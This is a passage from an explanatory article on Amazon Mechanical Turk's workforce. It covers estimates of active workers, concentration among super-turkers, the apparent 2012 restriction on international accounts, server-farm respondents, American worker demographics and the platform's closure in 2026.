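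The figure of 2,450 is much too low as a count of people active in a month. Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, searched the records of TurkPrime, a company whose software researchers used to run studies on MTurk. They found 250,810 workers who had completed at least one HIT posted through it, more than 226,500 of them in the United States. From January 2016 to April 2019, between 15,000 and 30,000 American workers took at least one of these HITs each month. About 80,000 to 85,000 American workers did so in each year from 2016 to 2018, and more than half of them were new.

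These are counts of worker accounts, so they don't depend on fitting a curve or assuming that every worker was equally likely to turn up in a sample. They are minimums for active accounts on MTurk as a whole, because they leave out anyone who did only other requesters' HITs. The counts of "new" workers are less certain, since someone could have labelled images for years before taking a first survey through TurkPrime.

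The paper came from TurkPrime's own team, and TurkPrime earned money when researchers recruited on MTurk. For one feature, it charged 2 cents plus 5 percent for each completed response. The company therefore stood to gain from a finding that the pool was "vast and largely unused." That is a reason to be careful with the paper's recommendations, but bias could hardly have produced a count of 250,810 accounts from a pool of 12,000.

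### Super-turkers

For *The Internet's hidden science factory*, Marder and Fritz (2015) of PBS interviewed Sarah Marshall, a 24-year-old in Booneville, Mississippi, who had completed roughly 20,000 academic surveys in five years. They spoke to her on a Tuesday, when she was on her 21st survey of the week. She saw one well-known puzzle, about the price of a bat and a ball, about once a day and always got it right.

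Researchers had started to worry about highly active workers because many experiments need participants who haven't seen the materials before. In 2014, Jesse Chandler, Pam Mueller and Gabriele Paolacci studied a sample of 16,408 HITs completed by 7,498 workers. According to Marder and Fritz, the most active 10 percent had done 41 percent of the HITs, and the researchers called this group "super Turkers". The term never had a fixed threshold. *MTurk 'Unscrubbed'* applied it to "quasi-professional respondents", while Robinson and colleagues wrote of "superworkers".

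David Rand, then at Yale, found that the median MTurk worker he surveyed had taken part in 300 academic studies, compared with 15 for the median participant in a traditional laboratory. His MTurk figure is probably too high for the whole workforce, because the people who take the most studies were also the most likely to take his survey. The undercount factor also measures this bias. The Beta curve fitted to the tracker survey implies that the average response came from someone about four times as likely to take part as the average worker.

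Estimates of how unequally workers shared the HITs differ a good deal:

| Source | Workers | Share of HITs | HITs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | Most active 20% | 80% | All work, by a rule from a blog post |
| Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, in Marder and Fritz | Most active 10% | 41% | Research studies |
| Litman | Most active 1% | 21% | Apparently studies run through TurkPrime |
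| Litman | Most active 10% | 74% | Apparently studies run through TurkPrime |
| Robinson and colleagues | Most experienced 5.7% | 42.2% | Studies run through TurkPrime |
| Robinson and colleagues | Most experienced 11.3% | Nearly two-thirds | Studies run through TurkPrime |

The 41 percent is low partly because the sample was small, with only about two HITs per worker, which left little room for some workers to do far more than others. The two sets of TurkPrime figures are closer than they look. *New Feature* (Litman, 2017), a post on the company's blog, gives no method but seems to rank workers by how many HITs they took. Robinson and colleagues grouped workers by experience, measured as the highest number of completed HITs required by any study each worker had taken. Some experienced workers had presumably slowed down or moved to other kinds of work, so a group chosen by experience will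 have done less than an equally large group chosen by activity.

Nobody had comparable figures for all the work on MTurk. Fort and colleagues calculated from Ipeirotis's 2010 survey that the 20 percent of workers who called MTurk a primary source of income did more than a third of all HITs, but this relied on self-reports. *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* used records of 3.8 million HITs of all kinds from 2,676 workers, an average of over 1,400 each, including HITs they returned unfinished. These workers had all installed a particular browser plugin, so their records can't show what share of the whole workforce's HITs they did.

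Robinson and colleagues thought so few people took so many of the studies mainly because of researchers' filters. Most researchers required an approval rate of 95 percent and at least 100 completed HITs, and the second condition alone excluded about 35 percent of workers. But the team's own experiment suggests instead that experienced workers mostly got to open studies first. When they posted a study with no filters, 97 percent of the people who took it had done more than 100 HITs. About 63 percent had done 5,000 or more, though such workers were only about a ninth of the pool. Novices may have gone instead to a second study, which the team posted at the same time for workers with fewer than 50 HITs. That study filled in about a day, roughly as fast as the others, so plenty of novices were willing to take part.

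## 2012 to 2026: limits on new international accounts, and the last surveys

In early 2010, between a third and a half of the people who answered surveys on MTurk were Indian. In the tracker survey, which began in March 2015, about one in six were. In between, Amazon seems to have made it harder for people outside the United States to open worker accounts, which could explain most of the fall.

### The restriction of 2012

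The evidence for this policy is mostly indirect. Difallah and colleagues date it to 2012 and write that it "restricted the enrollment of international workers", but they cite no source and give no details. Even specialists were unsure at the time. Vakharia and Lease (2013) compared MTurk with seven other platforms in *Beyond AMT*, and wrote only that MTurk "may even be no longer allowing international workers to join".

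Amazon doesn't seem to have told applicants much either. On an undated help page, it asked them for a name, an email address and a country of residence, and promised a decision by email within three business days. A rejected applicant later asked on Quora for the reason, which suggests that the email hadn't given one.

Ipeirotis explained why Amazon refused applicants in *Why was my Amazon Mechanical Turk registration denied?* (2017), on his blog Behind the Enemy Lines. He wrote that US rules against money laundering and tax evasion required Amazon to verify its workers' identities because it moved money for other people. He assumed that this was easier in Britain or Australia than in China, and that an applicant's chances depended on the country. This was his inference, and it concerned refusals in general rather than the 2012 restriction. Fraud and poor work are also plausible reasons for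 the restriction, since Vakharia and Lease report complaints about both, but they don't connect those complaints with it.

The identity explanation can't be complete. Amazon's 2020 post *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* describes checking the identity documents of every American worker, but "identity validation for all international Workers" was still planned. Amazon must therefore have been letting at least some international workers work without full checks.

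It is also unclear what happened to foreigners who already had accounts. Martin, O'Neill, Gupta and colleagues (2016) studied American and Indian workers through interviews, observation and forum posts. Their paper, *Turking in a Global Labour Market*, mentions "considerable rumours" that Amazon was closing Indian accounts on a large scale. They could not verify the rumours, and blamed Amazon's lack of transparency for this.

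Ordinary turnover would have been enough to explain the numbers, without mass closures. Suppose that Amazon admitted nobody from abroad after the middle of 2012, that foreign workers left at the rate Difallah and colleagues later estimated (half every 404 days), and that new arrivals kept the number of Americans steady. By March 2015, about 18 percent of the foreign workers would have remained. If the country shares in mid-2012 were the same as in Ipeirotis's survey of February 2010, the workforce would have become 83 percent American, 11 percent Indian and 6 percent from elsewhere. The calculation is rough because nobody knows the country mix in 2012 and the departure rate is based mostly on Americans in later years, but the result is close to what the tracker survey found.

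### Where the tracker survey's respondents lived

Between March 2015 and July 2017, 75 percent of the tracker survey's respondents lived in the United States and 16 percent in India. Canada came third with 1.1 percent, followed by Britain with 0.7 and the Philippines with 0.35. Difallah and colleagues compared the countries workers reported with the locations of their internet connections.

The American share of respondents varied with the time of day, from about 45 percent at 10:00 UTC, which is early morning in New York and mid-afternoon in India, to about 90 percent at midnight UTC, when most Indians were asleep. The 2014 study of daily sample composition had found no significant difference between morning and evening, but it compared only those two times and had far fewer responses. A researcher who posted a small survey and closed it when it filled up could have reported almost any American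 share between a half and nine-tenths, depending on the hour.

The tracker survey avoided this problem by running around the clock, but it probably over-represented Indians because it offered one place every 15 minutes, whether MTurk was busy or quiet. According to Pew Research Center's *Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (2016), activity on the site was usually lowest between 5 and 11 a.m. on the American East Coast, which is afternoon and evening in India. An Indian worker online then had fewer rivals for each place than an American had in the evening, so this bias would have arisen even if Indians were no keener on the survey than anyone else.

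Difallah and colleagues found that Indians were over-represented. They calculated how often each respondent had taken the survey over the 28 months, then used a regression to see which recorded characteristics were associated with frequent participation. Sex, household income and household size made no significant difference. Older workers took part slightly more often. Living in India had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.383, which makes the odds of taking part about *e*^0.38 = 1.46 times as high.

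If *s* is the true Indian share and Indians were 1.46 times as likely as others to respond, then

1.46*s* / (1.46*s* + 1 − *s*) = 0.16,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.115. An observed share of 16 percent therefore becomes about 11.5 percent, and the American share rises from 75 to about 79 percent. Difallah and colleagues put the true Indian share at 10 to 14 percent, instead of the 15 to 20 percent in the raw data.

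The correction could be too small or too large. It uses only people who answered at least once, and under the team's own model 78 percent of workers never did. If Indians were also less likely to be among those who never answered, their true share was even lower. But a worker who was present for all 28 months had many more chances to respond than one who joined in the last month. If few new Indians could join, the Indian respondents would have been mostly long-standing workers, who would seem unusually keen to respond only because they had been around longer. In that case the correction is too large.

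The bias was also the opposite of the one in 2009, when Ross and colleagues found that people who mostly took surveys were more likely to be American. The two kinds of survey were quite different, since the tracker survey took seconds, paid the equivalent of $6 an hour and let workers take part repeatedly. So a correction worked out for one survey can't simply be applied to another.

### The jump in May 2016

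Around May 2016 the American share of respondents dropped sharply, and the shares of Canada, Britain and other countries rose. Difallah and colleagues believe Amazon had reversed its 2012 policy. Over the following year the international share fell steadily back towards its April 2016 level.

The timing fits a reversal well, since a sudden rise in several countries at once is much more likely to come from a change at Amazon than from events in those countries. But Difallah and colleagues cite no announcement, and another change at Amazon, such as clearing a backlog of applications, could have had the same effect. They also don't mention a rise in India, which a full reversal should have produced. If Ipeirotis was right about identity checks, Amazon may have reopened registration mainly to countries where it could verify people easily.

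The reversal was partial at most. Amazon was still refusing some applicants in January 2017. In a 2019 post, *MTurk Worker Tips*, it warned that it might close an account if the worker's "true location is not eligible for registration", but it didn't list the ineligible places.

The fading is harder to explain. The new foreign workers may have left quickly, Amazon may have tightened registration again, or more Americans may have joined, which would lower other countries' shares even if no one there left. Foreign workers did have reasons to leave. Pew found that 19 percent of the groups of HITs posted in one week were open only to workers in the United States, as were 39 percent of those posted by academic requesters. Krystal Kauffman, an American worker who became the lead organiser of the workers' group Turkopticon, described the consequences in *What I Have Learned From International Turkers*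 (2021). One worker abroad got 70 percent of their work from a single requester. International workers also wanted to be paid into bank accounts instead of in Amazon gift cards.

The restriction therefore probably explains much of the change since 2010, but an American majority isn't in itself evidence of a restriction. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (2016), a study that recruited people to find bugs in software, had 2,207 respondents, of whom 71 percent were American, 17 percent Indian and 12 percent from elsewhere. The American share is consistent with Amazon's restrictions, as the researchers noted, but Ipeirotis had found an even higher share in March 2008, when there was no such restriction.

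### Bought accounts and borrowed locations

The restriction and the requesters' filters both made an American account more valuable. Someone who couldn't register, or who had registered and found little work, could buy or borrow one. Kauffman wrote that most workers she talked to knew of social media groups where people traded American accounts, and that new groups appeared whenever workers reported the old ones. Amazon said in 2020 that it was working with other companies to shut down websites where accounts changed hands. It also checked that workers were where they claimed to be, using the location of their internet connections and identifying details of their devices. Amazon didn't give the number of accounts involved in either of its posts.

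In the summer of 2018, researchers noticed a surge of bad answers to their surveys, many from the same few locations. Some suspected bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically, so TurkPrime investigated. The results appear in *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science. TurkPrime traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, large collections of computers. A person elsewhere can send traffic through one of these computers, so a website records the computer's location instead of the person's.

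TurkPrime then recruited 140 respondents from these locations and 100 from elsewhere for a new survey. Both groups passed the tests designed to catch bots. But the server-farm group did worse on a test of English and on questions about American culture, and nearly all its written answers were ungrammatical. TurkPrime concluded that the server-farm respondents were people with limited English.

That is good evidence that the respondents were not bots, but weaker evidence of where they were. Some people living in the United States speak little English, as Kauffman pointed out in a different context. But they have little reason to connect through an American server farm, so most of these respondents were probably abroad.

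This undermines the usual check on workers' answers about their country, and so also the high match rate David Rand found. If a worker in another country says "United States" and connects through an American server, the answer and the connection will match. The tracker survey's check had the same weakness, so its estimate of the share of workers who were American may be too high. The size of the error depends on how many respondents disguised their location, which the check couldn't detect.

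Kauffman objected to other workers blaming foreigners for account trading. She accepted that some workers bought accounts, though she had never met one who had, and noted that people rarely mentioned the Americans selling them. She called it "not a 'country problem' but rather a turker problem". Her point matters for the surveys too, because an American, or someone with an American's details, had to open every traded American account.

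By 2023 some workers were also using language models to do HITs, so fluent written English was no longer good evidence of who had answered a survey, or even that a person had written the answer.

### The American workers, 2015 to 2022

More is known about American workers than about any others. Pew surveyed them in November 2015 and varied the pay to see whether it changed who responded, but found only minor differences. That makes it less likely that the low pay Ipeirotis offered badly distorted the early surveys, at least among Americans. Pew's result doesn't cover India, where the same few cents were worth more.

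Pew's respondents were better educated than American workers but had lower household incomes. Fifty-one percent had a college degree, compared with 36 percent of working adults, and 74 percent had a household income of $75,000 or less, compared with 47 percent. The respondents were also much younger, which may explain part of the income gap. Seventy-seven percent were white, compared with 65 percent of working adults.

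Of the 2,884 people who answered the longer version of the survey, just over half said they earned less than $5 an hour, and 25 percent said they got all or most of their income from MTurk. In Ipeirotis's 2010 survey, only 13 percent of American respondents said MTurk was their "primary" source of income, even though that wording was looser, so American respondents had probably come to depend more on MTurk.

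Workers in this group were less likely to be graduates (32 percent, compared with 58 percent of those with other significant income). About 61 percent lived in households with less than $40,000 a year, compared with 37 percent of the rest. Despite their experience, they didn't earn noticeably more per hour. Half made less than $5 an hour, almost the same share as among the others. Fifty-nine percent of women earned under $5 an hour, compared with 47 percent of men, and the gap remained when Pew took account of age, race, household income and hours.

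The evidence for the 2020s is more limited. In the post *Demographics of People on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Moss and Litman describe American workers in 2020 using the database of CloudResearch (formerly TurkPrime). The database covers only people who took studies through that company, and the post doesn't give their number. *Mintaka* (2022), which presents a collection of questions for testing question-answering software, provides a much smaller sample. Its creators paid 516 workers to write questions and invited all of them to take a demographic survey, which 400 completed.

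| | Tracker survey, US workers, 2015–17 | Pew, November 2015 | Moss and Litman, 2020 | *Mintaka*, published 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 55% | About half | 57% | Fewer than half |
| Age | Not given separately for the US | 88% aged 49 or under | 37% in their thirties, 17% in their forties | 72% aged 25–44, 2% aged 18–24 |
| College degree | Not asked | 51% | Not given | 61% |
| Household income | Median about $47,000 | 74% at $75,000 or less | Median about $53,000 (interpolated) | Not given |

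In the surveys, workers were younger than Americans in general. Among workers of all countries in the tracker survey, 60 percent were born after 1980, compared with 40 percent of working-age Americans. The surveys found different proportions of men and women, but *Mintaka*'s result is weak evidence because its sample was small and people who enjoy writing trivia questions may not be typical. A survey that attracts older workers will find more women, since only about 30 percent of workers aged 50 or over in the CloudResearch data were men.

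Moss and Litman's own table shows that workers had lower household incomes than the U.S. population, although they say that the income of workers "mirrors the U.S. population". Only 17 percent of the workers had household incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 30 percent of Americans. The workers' median, estimated by interpolation, was about $11,000 below the population's. The tracker survey had shown a similar gap a few years earlier, with a median of $47,000 for American workers and $57,000 for the country.

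None of these later figures cover India or any other country, so they can't show how the international workforce changed. Amazon was still changing its rules for international workers. In July 2023 it told workers in certain countries to complete a tax interview by 30 September or risk losing access, according to an email copied in *Just got this email, they are doing it again* (2023), a thread on a workers' forum. Amazon attributed the demand to a European Union directive on tax reporting.

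### The closure

Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers on 30 July 2026. In a banner above its *Acceptable Use Policy*, Amazon said that the change would not affect existing users. On 25 August, news broke that MTurk would close altogether.

In *Mechanical Turk is Closing* (2026), Kauffman wrote that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most of the workers she encountered heard the news from other workers. Amazon's email followed on 27 August. She described hundreds of thousands of workers in more than 200 countries losing income they had relied on. The figure of hundreds of thousands may come from Amazon's old total of registered workers, since she gives no count of those still active in 2026.

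MTurk closed permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters still had the usual 30 days to review finished HITs. Workers had until 30 October to confirm how they wanted to receive their last earnings, and Amazon later extended the deadline to 30 November.
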